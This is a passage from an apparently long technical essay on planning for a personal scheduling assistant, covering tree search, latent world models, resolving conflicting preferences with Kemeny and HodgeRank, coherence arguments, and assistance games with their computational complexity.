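The first term is the average value found so far. The second is a bonus that is large for actions to which the policy assigns high probability and which the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the bonus's weight.

Suppose the assistant has run 25 simulations for six o'clock, with values between 0 and 1 and $c = 1$:

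| Option | Visits | Average value | Policy | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 16 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Home | 8 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Cinema | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

In the next simulation, the search tries "home" because it has tried that action only half as often as the gym, even though its average is lower. After the last simulation, the program takes the action with the most visits, and it can keep the part of the tree below that action for its next decision.

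The rule never permanently excludes an option, because the bonus of an unvisited option keeps growing as the others collect visits. But the search may end before the option gets its first visit. Suppose the policy gives an option a probability of 0.01, unvisited options have an average value of zero, and the best of the others has an average value and bonus that add up to 0.75. The option gets its first visit only when $0.01 \times \sqrt{N}$ exceeds 0.75, which takes more than 5,625 simulations, so a search with 4,000 simulations would never try it.

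AlphaZero then trains the network on the results of its searches. It adjusts the policy towards each action's share of the visits and the value towards the result of the game. In the six o'clock example, the policy's probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would move towards 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The search plays better than the network alone, so training on its results improves the network. The improved network makes the next searches better, and these provide better training data.

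AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, so its simulations are exact. Its 2019 successor, MuZero, uses a similar search with a learned world model. One part of its network turns an observation into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the reward for an action, and a third returns the policy and value. Training only requires the internal states to predict the rewards, values and policy that the search uses, so they can omit other visible details. If an assistant's model is trained this way and the preferences later change, it may lack information that the new preferences depend on.

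Moving through the search tree also takes computation, because every simulation starts at the top and takes longer as the tree gets deeper. This hardly matters in Go, where evaluating a position takes far longer. But Asai found that in classical planning, where plans can be very long, tree search sometimes evaluated less than a thousandth as many states per second as greedy best-first search. He therefore runs a short best-first search from each state that the tree search selects, with more steps for deeper states. Across three heuristics and two sets of competition problems with a five-minute limit, greedy search solved 252 problems, the ordinary tree search 247 and the modified one 328. The assistant makes only 12 decisions, so its tree is too shallow for this to be a problem.

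### Dividing a budget between planning and learning

A program like AlphaZero can spend its training time on long searches, which give better decisions and training data, or on short searches, which leave time for more decisions and more data. Moerland, Deichler and colleagues tested this trade-off in *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) on three control tasks with perfect simulators. They fixed the total time for planning, training and acting, and varied only the number of simulations before each action.

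| Task | Total time | Best number of simulations per action |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 500 seconds | 8 |
| MountainCar (swinging a car up a hill) | 150 minutes | 32 |
| RaceCar (driving to a ball) | 270 minutes | 32 |

In all three tasks, an intermediate number of simulations per action worked best. On RaceCar, the program completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per action, 332 with 32, and 93 with 128. With 16, the policy quickly settled on behaviour that scored worse than the behaviour learned with 32, probably because the short searches gave unreliable training data. With 128, learning progressed much as it did with 32 but took longer because each episode required more planning.

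Moerland and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times and used one set of training settings per task, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. For comparison, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in Go, and AlphaZero used 800 in chess and shogi. The experiments by Moerland and colleagues also concern the budget for training, not how long to search before a single decision once training is over.

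A designer can also leave search out of training. Scheiermann and Konen trained a simple value function for the board game Othello without search and added Monte Carlo tree search only when the program played. Training took less than two hours on an ordinary processor. With 10,000 simulations per move, the program beat Edax, a very strong Othello program with adjustable playing strength, up to level 7. According to Scheiermann and Konen, most other programs that learned from scratch had beaten Edax only up to level 2. They acknowledge that searching throughout training gives better results overall, but it takes far more computation.

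### Reusing the values that a search finds

AlphaZero trains its policy on how often the search visited each action and discards the values that the search estimated. Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) argue in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* that this works poorly when searches are short. If most actions are bad and the search can try only a few, it will visit mostly bad ones, and training on the visit counts will make the policy more likely to choose them.

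Their method, SAVE, trains a network $Q_\theta(s,a)$ to predict the value of each action and counts this prediction as if it were the result of one earlier visit. After the search has actually tried an action $n$ times, with results $R_1, \dots, R_n$, its estimate is

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{Q_\theta(s,a) + R_1 + \dots + R_n}{n+1}.$$

If the network estimates the cinema's value at 0.8 and three simulations return 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the search's estimate falls to 0.4. SAVE then trains the network to match both the search's estimates and the rewards the agent actually receives, so the next search starts with a lower value for the cinema.

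Learning only from actions that the agent takes would not correct this error. The search would find that the cinema is worse than predicted, the person would go home, and the network would learn only about going home. It would keep overrating the cinema, and every later search would have to use simulations to rediscover this.

To test the method, Hamrick and colleagues built an environment called Tightrope, a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each. Safe actions lead to the next state, and all others end the attempt. In the hardest version, 95% of actions end the attempt and the only reward is at the end of the chain. An agent acting at random would cross the chain about once in ten trillion attempts, so the researchers also trained the agents on easier versions with the reward at other states.

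After 500 attempts, SAVE had solved every version with a reward at each step and most of the versions with a single reward. An agent modelled on AlphaZero often failed to learn which actions were safe when searches were short and most actions were bad. With long searches, both agents reliably succeeded. Hamrick and colleagues designed Tightrope to expose the weakness of visit counts, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But they also report that SAVE earned higher rewards with fewer training steps in block-building tasks and Atari games. All their experiments used a perfect world model.

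### Planning in learned latent world models

Much of the 2026 work on planning uses latent world models. An encoder turns a camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and a second network predicts how each action changes this list. The planner searches through these lists, so it doesn't have to predict whole images.

*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the cross-entropy method with typical settings. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, simulates each for five steps and keeps the 30 best. It then draws the next 300 around the average of those 30, with the same spread. After 30 rounds it has scored 9,000 sequences to produce one plan. At the assistant's speed of a millisecond per sequence, this would take nine seconds, though graphics processors can simulate many sequences at once.

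The standard tests are simulated control tasks. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and in TwoRoom, an agent goes through a doorway to reach a point. The planner receives an image of the desired result and searches for the actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to the encoded image. The score depends only on the final state and involves no human comparisons of outcomes, so this objective is not a model of human preferences.

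*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation in two ways. A network first proposes a complete plan, and the search then examines only variations on it, with 64 candidates in each of two rounds. The world model also predicts each candidate's final state directly, skipping the states in between. By the paper's formula, planning takes 133 world-model predictions, compared with 645 for a search of the same size that simulates every step.

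Over the four tasks, Fast-JEPA succeeded in 96.50% of attempts and took 10.88 milliseconds per plan. INTACT, a rival method, succeeded in 95.58% and took 26.19 milliseconds, 2.41 times as long. The researchers ran both methods themselves, with three trained models and 100 attempts per task for each. Speed is Fast-JEPA's clearer advantage, because the success rates differ by less than one percentage point and each method's average varied by about 0.6 points between its trained models.

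Removing parts of Fast-JEPA shows how much each one contributed:

| Version | Average success | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 96.33% | 10.78 ms |
| Proposed plan without search | 93.83% | 5.53 ms |
| Search without a proposed plan | 68.17% | 5.27 ms |
| Complete method, simulating every step | 96.08% | 20.54 ms |

Most of the performance came from the learned proposal, and the search added 2.5 percentage points. With so few candidates, a search without a learned proposal often fails to find a good plan.

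Speed matters more when the world changes during planning. Zhang and colleagues built versions of the tasks in which the target or the doorway moves and the simulation continues while the planner computes. On these versions, Fast-JEPA succeeded in 73.83% of attempts and INTACT in 56.25%. LeWM, an earlier method that takes about 0.77 seconds per plan, fell from 82.42% on the original tasks to 1.75%.

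An assistant could use a learned proposal, but it would gain little from predicting the final state directly. If a day's score is the sum of its hourly scores, the assistant needs the predicted state at each of the 12 hours, and predicting each one directly takes as many predictions as simulating the day step by step.

The quality of the latent states can matter more than the amount of search. Shi and colleagues trained one type of world model on the same PushT movements, rendered in either one visual style or 24. Success fell from 72.2% with one style to 9.1% with 24. Training the encoder so that another network could infer the action taken between two successive latent states raised success with 24 styles to 77.2%. The same planner scored 9,000 action sequences in every case, but with a poor encoding, the best-scoring sequences often failed.

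Distance to the goal image is also an imperfect measure of progress. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, checked how well it ranks pairs of states in recorded PushT demonstrations by the number of steps between them. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. A measure they trained on the order of steps in the recordings reached 0.95, and planning with it raised success in TwoRoom from 97.4% to 100%. But a measure that ranks recorded states almost perfectly is not necessarily the best one to plan with. In PushT and Cube, where the agent has to touch and move objects, they still planned with plain distance, but in latent states that the additional training had improved, which raised success in Cube by 14.2 points.

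### Whether heuristics survive a change of preferences

If the person's preferences change, the assistant can give its search a new preference model. The search stays fast only if the old heuristics still work, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that a search process can work for a wide range of goals. In his example of planning a trip to the grocery store, a person with a full calendar and shops everywhere first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than thinking up whole trips and comparing them. An hour at the end of the day is best because frozen food has to go home quickly. Each step solves a small problem and rules out many plans.

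Wentworth gives two reasons why such shortcuts carry over to new goals. First, many shortcuts depend mainly on the environment. Someone with little time should start with the calendar whether they are planning a workout, a meeting or a film. Second, there are general methods for producing new shortcuts, such as ignoring most of a problem's constraints and solving what remains. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight-line distance, which works as an estimate for any start and destination.

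Critics reply that good heuristics are specific to the goal as well as the setting, and must become more specialised as systems become more capable. A system that can consider only a million plans out of an astronomical number depends mostly on whatever generates those million. If the goal were replaced but the old generator kept, the system would be choosing among plans made for the old goal. The critics also doubt that training would produce general heuristics in a system that only ever has one goal, since specialised ones would be more efficient.

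Wentworth answers that a search has to solve many subproblems on the way to any goal. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for instance, includes a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A process that accepts any destination can handle all of these, so it is useful even to a system with a single final goal. Some critics find this plausible but still expect systems to be closely tuned to the tasks they were trained on and to rely less on search.

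The experiments support each side on a different point. $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$ is the kind of general method Wentworth describes, since it produces an estimate for any goal in any domain by simplifying the problem. It solved 243 tasks, while heuristics written for particular domains solved 373, so specialisation helped a lot. But these heuristics were specialised to a domain, not to a single goal. The one for Blocksworld takes the desired arrangement of blocks as input and works for arrangements it was never tested on. The network that proposes plans in Fast-JEPA similarly takes the goal image as input, and handled moving targets without retraining.

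However, all of these goals, such as a new arrangement of blocks, are of the same type as those used in development. A change in someone's preferences may introduce a different type of goal, for instance if they start to care about the variety of their day and not only about each hour. No experiment described here tested whether a heuristic still works after that kind of change.

When the person's preferences change, the effect on the assistant's estimates depends on how it computes them. Opening hours and travel times remain valid. The optimistic estimate for A* uses the highest possible score at each hour, so the planner can recalculate it from the new preference model and keep the guarantee that A* finds the highest-scoring day. A value network trained on the old scores doesn't provide that guarantee. If the person comes to love the cinema, the network will underestimate evenings that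 include it, and A* may return a worse day.

A learned ranking is the most fragile when preferences change, because the new preference model never scores the options that the ranking removes. If the change lowers the probability of keeping the right option at each cut from 0.95 to 0.8, the probability that the best plan survives all twelve cuts is only 7%. The assistant would still score 4,096 days correctly under the new preferences, but most of those days would be ones that suited the old preferences.

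Even if new preferences require new heuristics, replacing them may not cost much. Corrêa and colleagues paid less than a dollar per domain for the heuristics that DeepSeek R1 wrote, though generating them took five to seven hours. Gemini 2.0 Flash took about five minutes, and its heuristics solved 296 tasks, still more than $h^{\mathrm{FF}}$ did. Choosing the best of the 25 candidates requires additional computation, because the planner has to run each one on the training tasks. To judge the results, a classical planner only has to check whether it reached the goal, but an assistant would need a preference model that already reflects the new preferences.

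## Settling conflicts between preferences

A planner needs to be able to compare any two days. The preference model allows this by giving each day a single score, but that score may hide conflicts between the person's preferences.

Someone may prefer an evening at the gym to the cinema, the cinema to dinner with friends, and dinner with friends to the gym. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever evening the assistant picks, the person prefers a different one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes how a cycle can cost money. A person who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples would pay a tiny amount each time to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear, and the pear for an apple, ending up with the same fruit and less money.

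Two options can also be unranked, which is different from being equally good. Someone who is indifferent between a day in the mountains and a day at the museum will choose the mountains if that trip includes a free lunch. Someone who still can't decide after the lunch is added has not ranked the two days.

A person may be able to rank all days by enjoyment and by health without knowing how much enjoyment a point of health is worth. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that having several criteria can also cause a cycle. Suppose the gym is the cheapest evening, followed by the cinema and then dinner. The cinema is the most restful, followed by dinner and then the gym. Dinner offers the most company, followed by the gym and then the cinema. Someone who prefers whichever option wins on two of these three criteria will prefer the gym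 to the cinema, the cinema to dinner, and dinner to the gym, which is the cycle described above.

Different people's preferences can conflict in the same way, for instance when the assistant plans a day for a couple. But one person can decide how much health matters compared with enjoyment, while two people also have to agree on how much weight to give each person's wishes.

### Plans that no other plan beats

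One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto set. A planner can discard all other plans without knowing how the person weighs the criteria, but the Pareto set may still be very large.

Suppose each of the 12 decisions has two options, and at step $i$ one option gives $2^i$ points of enjoyment and the other gives $2^i$ points of health. Every plan has a total of 8,190 points, but no two plans have the same split between enjoyment and health. A plan with more enjoyment therefore has less health, so all 4,096 plans are in the Pareto set, and each further decision doubles the size of the set.

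Scalarization combines the criteria into one score, usually by a weighted sum:

$$U_w(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + w_2 u_2(x) + \dots + w_k u_k(x), \qquad w_i > 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is the score of plan $x$ on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight. The plan with the highest weighted sum is always in the Pareto set, because a plan that dominated it would have a higher sum. If each criterion is a sum over hours, the weighted sum is too, so the assistant can still use dynamic programming.

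With weights of 0.6 for enjoyment and 0.4 for health, the planner picks enjoyment at each step, so it makes 12 comparisons instead of listing 4,096 plans. But the resulting day has 8,190 points of enjoyment and none of health. Any unequal weighting produces one of the two extremes, and equal weights make all plans tie. Someone who wants a balanced day would prefer to spend the last step on one criterion and the first 11 on the other, which gives 4,096 points to one and 4,094 to the other.

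Some plans in the Pareto set can't win under any weights:

| Day | Enjoyment | Health |
|---|---|---|
| At the beach | 10 | 0 |
| Training | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 |

No other day dominates the mixed day, but a planner that maximizes a weighted sum will never choose it. Whatever the weights, the mixed day scores 4 and the better of the other two days scores at least 5. A planner could select the mixed day by maximizing the lower of the two totals. But that score isn't a sum over hours, so dynamic programming would have to keep track of several combinations of totals in each state.

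### Repairing a cycle

A planner has to overrule at least one of the person's preferences to turn a cycle into a ranking. Suppose the person compared each pair of evenings 10 times, and preferred the gym to the cinema 9 times, the cinema to dinner 7 times, and dinner to the gym 6 times.

The Kemeny method, which John Kemeny introduced in 1959, picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments:

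| Ranking, best first | Judgments contradicted, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Gym, cinema, dinner | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| Dinner, gym, cinema | 4 + 1 + 7 = 12 |
| Gym, dinner, cinema | 6 + 1 + 7 = 14 |
| Cinema, dinner, gym | 3 + 4 + 9 = 16 |
| Cinema, gym, dinner | 9 + 6 + 3 = 18 |
| Dinner, cinema, gym | 7 + 9 + 4 = 20 |

The same problem can also be stated as a graph problem, with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, labeled with the winner's lead (8, 4 or 2 here). The best ranking reverses the set of arrows with the smallest total lead whose reversal removes all cycles. In this example, that set contains only the arrow from dinner to the gym. Finding this set is the minimum feedback arc set problem.

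Three options can be ranked in only six ways, but 20 options can be ranked in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Dynamic programming avoids checking every ranking, because the penalty for placing an option below a group of others doesn't depend on the order within the group. It still needs an entry for every possible group, about a million for 20 options and $10^{18}$ for 60.

Finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proves that this is true even for three complete rankings, which is what someone with three criteria has. The question had been open for 25 years. With two rankings the problem is easy, because each of them is an optimal compromise. The OpenAI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, and Peters simplified it with the help of AI models and also produced a version that a computer can check. *The Complexity of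 Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that the problem is still NP-hard if every pair of options has the same lead, so the difficulty doesn't come from weighing large leads against small ones.

Approximation is easier. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, note that when every pair has a winner, polynomial-time algorithms can get as close to the optimum as desired. They also give exact polynomial-time algorithms for a special class of these problems. But the general guarantee may have little practical use, because in the version that *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019) describes, the running time is the number of options raised to a power that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

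Jiang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by solving a different problem. Their method, HodgeRank, gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$ so that differences between scores match the leads as closely as possible:

$$\min_s \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij})^2.$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the lead of option $i$ over option $j$ (negative if $j$ won), and $w_{ij}$ is the number of times the person compared them. This is a least-squares problem, and solving it for $n$ options takes time at most proportional to $n^3$. A thousand options require on the order of a billion operations, which take a few seconds.

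If the person has compared every pair equally often, an option's score is the sum of its leads divided by $n$. The gym gets (8 − 2)/3 = 2, dinner gets (2 − 4)/3 = −0.67, and the cinema gets (4 − 8)/3 = −1.33. Both methods put the gym first, but HodgeRank puts dinner above the cinema because the person chose the gym over the cinema so often. If the gym is closed, HodgeRank selects dinner, although the person preferred the cinema to dinner seven times out of ten.

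HodgeRank's order contradicts 14 judgments, compared with 10 for Kemeny's. When every pair is compared equally often, HodgeRank is equivalent to the Borda count, which orders options by their total wins. *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* reports that the Borda order contradicts at most five times as many judgments as the best order.

The fit also measures how cyclic the preferences are. The scores predict a lead of 3.33 for the gym over the cinema, but the actual lead is 8. All three leads around the cycle exceed their predicted values by the same amount, 4.67, and the squares of these errors add up to 78% of the sum of the squared leads. Jiang and colleagues take a large error of this kind as a sign that no ranking describes the preferences well.

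The usual way of training assistants already removes such cycles, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes there are none. The designers may therefore never notice the conflict. When each pair is compared equally often, the model also ranks options by total wins: 13 for the gym, 9 for dinner and 8 for the cinema.

A repair can also overturn preferences that were consistent. The essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* tested this on randomly generated preferences. With seven options, groups of options that had a consistent order kept it about 93% of the time when the repair made as few changes as possible, and 83% of the time with HodgeRank. HodgeRank had no information about how strong each preference was. Random preferences may also be much less consistent than a person's.

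### Agreement between several people

When several people choose together, the result depends on how many of them have to agree. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, give an example in which Alice, Bob and Chuck choose a dinner. All three prefer meat with red wine to fish with red wine, so fish with red wine is not in the Pareto set. Meat with white wine is in the set because no other dinner is better for everyone, but it loses a majority vote to meat with red wine, which Alice and Chuck prefer.

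Majority voting settles more conflicts than unanimity, but it can take more computation and may still fail to produce a winner. If three people each ranked the evenings in the earlier example by a different one of the three criteria, their majority votes would form a cycle. Lukasiewicz and Malizia study groups whose members' preferences form acyclic CP-nets, the graphs of conditional preferences described earlier. In these groups, some option is always in the Pareto set, meaning that no other option is preferred by everyone. Deciding whether there is an option that no majority would replace is complete for a class that specialists expect to be harder than NP. Unanimity is simpler to check because one dissenter is enough to refute it.

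Reaching agreement also takes communication, and Nayebi (2026) calculates how much in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. In his model, $N$ agents, including people and AI systems, consider $M$ objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is real, and they exchange messages about the scores they expect. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $1-\delta$.

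An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), illustrates the process with a person, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Alice sends Rob the score she expects. Rob rules out every state in which she would have sent a different score, recalculates his own expected score and sends it to her. Alice then does the same with his message.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and initial beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

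$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. Twice as many objectives need twice as much communication, and twice as many agents need four times as much. Unlimited computing power doesn't help. For one natural class of methods, in which the agents first establish common initial beliefs and no single bit carries more than a fixed amount of evidence, the bound rises to $M N^2\,[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)]$. Here $\nu$ measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. If the states are the assistant's $10^{12}$ possible days, this is an enormous amount of communication unless the beliefs are almost identical at the start.

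Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. He advises designers to reduce the number of objectives or prioritize them, and to focus checks on the situations where safety matters most.

The general bound alone is weak support for this advice in a household. For two people, an assistant and three objectives, $MN^2$ is only 27. The bound becomes prohibitive when there are very many objectives or agents. The model also mainly covers disagreement about how to score each objective, but two people can agree that a day scores 0.9 for health and 0.2 for enjoyment and still disagree about whether it is a good day. An objective could instead record which action is best, but the model would then take the standard for "best" as given.

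### Whether settling conflicts saves computation

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* suggests that agents might make their preferences consistent to avoid wasting resources and to make their own future behaviour easier to reason about. For a planner, this argument has four premises:

1. A planner with unsettled conflicts has to carry several candidate plans.
2. The number of candidates grows with the horizon.
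3. Settling the conflicts leaves one candidate.
4. Settling them costs less than it saves.

A planner that needs only one acceptable day doesn't have to carry several candidates. It can choose any positive weights and find the best day under them, which is certain to be in the Pareto set. But it has to use the same weights at every hour. Suppose it has these options:

| Time | Option | Enjoyment | Health |
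|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Café | 3 | 0 |
| Nine | Stretching | 0 | 1 |
| Ten | Swimming | 0 | 3 |
| Ten | Television | 1 | 0 |

Neither option dominates the other at any single hour, but stretching followed by television gives one point on each preference, while the café followed by swimming gives three on each. To avoid the worse plan, the planner has to compare complete days or use the same exchange rate between the preferences at every hour. A fixed rate settles the conflict, at least for that day. The planner needs a full list of candidate days only if the person wants to choose from them later, or if it is looking for a balanced day that no weighted sum selects.

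The number of candidates usually grows with the horizon, but not always exponentially. Suppose actions have predictable results and each hour earns a whole number of points from 0 to 10 for enjoyment and another for health. A day's total enjoyment is then between 0 and 120. For each possible total, dynamic programming keeps only the plan with the highest health score, so it stores at most 121 candidates per state. The assistant's two-minute calculation then needs about 14.5 million more additions, which take about a second. If the scores have decimals, rounding each to a whole number changes a day's total by at most six points.

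More criteria make the list much longer. The limit is 14,641 candidates per state with three criteria and about 214 million with five. Doubling the horizon roughly doubles the limit for two criteria and multiplies it by 16 for five. So an assistant with many criteria and precise scores has good reason to settle some conflicts first, while one with two criteria and rough scores may not need to.

Settling the conflicts usually leaves one candidate, or several tied ones from which the planner can pick freely. But when the aim is to change as few preferences as possible, several repairs can be equally good and produce different rankings. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* examined every possible pattern of preferences between five options, including patterns with unranked pairs. The patterns had an average of 9.4 equally good repairs, and only about 10% had a single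 one. HodgeRank always gives one set of scores, although some options may tie.

The time needed to settle a conflict depends on the kind of conflict. HodgeRank settles cycles in a few seconds, even with a thousand options. When two criteria conflict, the assistant can ask the person to choose between pairs of days, and each answer halves the range of possible weights. Seven answers narrow the range to less than one percentage point. At 20 seconds each, the answers take the person more than two minutes and save the computer about one second in the example with whole points.

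The saving is larger if it includes the person's time. A person choosing among 121 days by comparing them one after another would need 120 comparisons, or 40 minutes, and would have to do it again the next day. The assistant can reuse the weights until the preferences change. So with few criteria, settling the conflict mainly saves the person's time.

### Objections and replies

A single score doesn't show how the criteria were traded off. The planner can preserve this information by storing the score on each criterion separately and applying the weights only when it chooses, much as the successor representation does.

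The weights may also be wrong. Suppose enjoyment deserves a weight of 0.4 but the assistant uses 0.6. It then picks the day at the beach over the training day, even though the correct weights give the beach 4 points and training 6. With totals of up to 120, an error of 0.1 in the weight can change a day's score by up to 12 points, so the chosen day can be up to 24 points worse than the best. The planner can check whether the same day wins under all plausible weights. The error doesn't matter if it does, but otherwise the planner has a reason to keep several candidates or ask the person.

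Some critics doubt that intelligent agents have a fixed set of weights. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues, with low confidence by its own account, that the values of people and animals are context-dependent influences on decisions, and that a single fixed utility function describes them poorly. For example, an animal might play when it is safe and fed, look for food when it is hungry, run from danger, and freeze when it is both hungry and in danger. It would resolve every conflict without measuring hunger and fear on a common scale.

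This is a good objection to the claim that settling conflicts requires a single utility function, but a weaker one to the efficiency argument. The animal's conflicts are already settled because each situation has one response, so it doesn't have to keep track of several candidates. Switching priorities can still be wasteful over a longer plan. For example, someone who cares mostly about health at nine and mostly about enjoyment at ten will choose stretching and then television.

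One reply to the essay is that agents tend to resolve the conflicts they notice between things they care about, without becoming maximizers of one overall function. They may not want to become maximizers, since their present preferences could oppose the change. AI Impacts also thinks the pressure towards consistency exists but may often be too weak to matter. For the pressure to make an agent consistent, the agent has to be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely loss has to be large enough to be a priority and motivate the agent to become consistent.

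Another dispute is about coherence theorems, which supposedly show that an agent will lose things it values unless it maximizes expected utility. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes that the agent can rank all options, so it can't show that an agent loses anything by leaving some unranked.

A separate argument for this uses a series of swaps. Suppose a person prefers the mountains with lunch to the mountains without lunch, and can't rank either against the museum. They might swap the mountains with lunch for the museum, and then the museum for the mountains without lunch. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with a day they like less than the one they started with.

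Critics reply that the person doesn't have to make both swaps. The person can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. If they know in advance which swaps they will be offered and their strict preferences are transitive, this rule protects them from such losses without ever requiring them to act against a preference. So the swaps don't show that leaving options unranked must lead to losses.

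But following the rule can take a lot of computation, because the planner has to remember the options it has turned down. With ten such options, dynamic programming takes as long as it did for the person who likes variety. A planner that picks an undominated plan for the whole day in advance doesn't need this memory if everything goes as predicted. If the client may cancel at one o'clock, fixed weights let the planner choose again without remembering the options it rejected that morning.

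## When the learned preferences are uncertain or wrong

Every method so far has treated the preference model's scores as correct. But an hour of comparisons leaves much about a person's preferences uncertain, and some of what the model has learned will be false. An assistant can represent the uncertainty by keeping several preference models that fit the evidence and giving each a probability, but it has no similar record of which learned preferences are false.

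Keeping several models doesn't by itself make planning much harder. Suppose there is a 60% probability that the person wants a lively day and a 40% probability that they want a quiet one, and the assistant will learn nothing more before the evening. A plan's expected score is then 0.6 times its score under the "lively" model plus 0.4 times its score under the "quiet" one. If both scores are sums over hours, dynamic programming still takes only a few minutes, as it does with a weighted sum of criteria. Planning takes more computation when the assistant can learn more during the day, because an action may then be worth taking for the information it provides.

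### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines one by extending the Markov decision process. At each step, in state $s$, the person takes an action $a^H$ and the assistant takes an action $a^R$. Both receive the score $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's preferences. At first, the assistant knows only how probable each $\theta$ is, but it can learn more by observing the state and the person's actions.

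In one example, a person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If $\theta$ is 0.52, a person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot can infer only that $\theta$ is above one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead made one paperclip and one staple, they would lose 0.04 points, but a robot that expects such signals would make 50 of each, worth 50. So an assistant may learn too little from watching people do what would be best if they were alone.

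Suppose a designer has a fixed description of the person's behaviour, a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ that gives the probability of each action in state $s$ given the person's preferences $\theta$. The person can then be treated as part of the environment. The full state is $(s, \theta)$, but the assistant sees only $s$, and the person's actions give it noisy evidence about $\theta$. Rohin Shah and co-authors showed in 2020 that finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with a partly hidden state.

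The assistant's belief $b(\theta)$ is the probability it gives to each possible set of preferences. After every action of the person, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta')}.$$

An assistant might start with a 40% probability that a person wants a quiet day and a 60% probability that they want a lively one. If people who want a quiet day answer their mail alone at eight o'clock 80% of the time, and people who want a lively day do so 30% of the time, then seeing the person do this raises the probability of "quiet" to 0.32 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 64%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant can choose optimal actions from the current state and this belief alone, without storing the rest of the history.

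### Planning over beliefs

The belief becomes part of the state, so the planner needs a value for each combination of state and belief. There are infinitely many beliefs, but it can round every probability to a whole percentage. The assistant's two-minute calculation then grows as follows, even if averaging over the person's reactions takes no extra time:

| Possible sets of preferences | Rounded beliefs | Planning time |
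|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 101 | 3.4 hours |
| 3 | 5,151 | 7 days |
| 5 | 4.6 million | 17 years |
| 10 | 4.3 trillion | 16 million years |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete. Bylander proved the same for planning from short descriptions, but hidden states make planning this hard even when the description lists every state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an optimal policy most likely can't be carried out efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance, so amortization probably can't be a general solution either.

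Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't remove the difficulty. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best, or within a constant number of points. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that if plans have no time limit, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. That result doesn't apply to a 12-hour day, for which a computer could in principle try every plan.

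As with visible states, structure can make a particular problem much easier. Suppose the person either smiles or doesn't after each hour, and the probability of a smile depends only on $\theta$. The belief then depends only on the number of smiles so far, so there is one possible belief at eight in the morning and twelve at seven in the evening. Planning takes 13 minutes, however many sets of preferences are possible.

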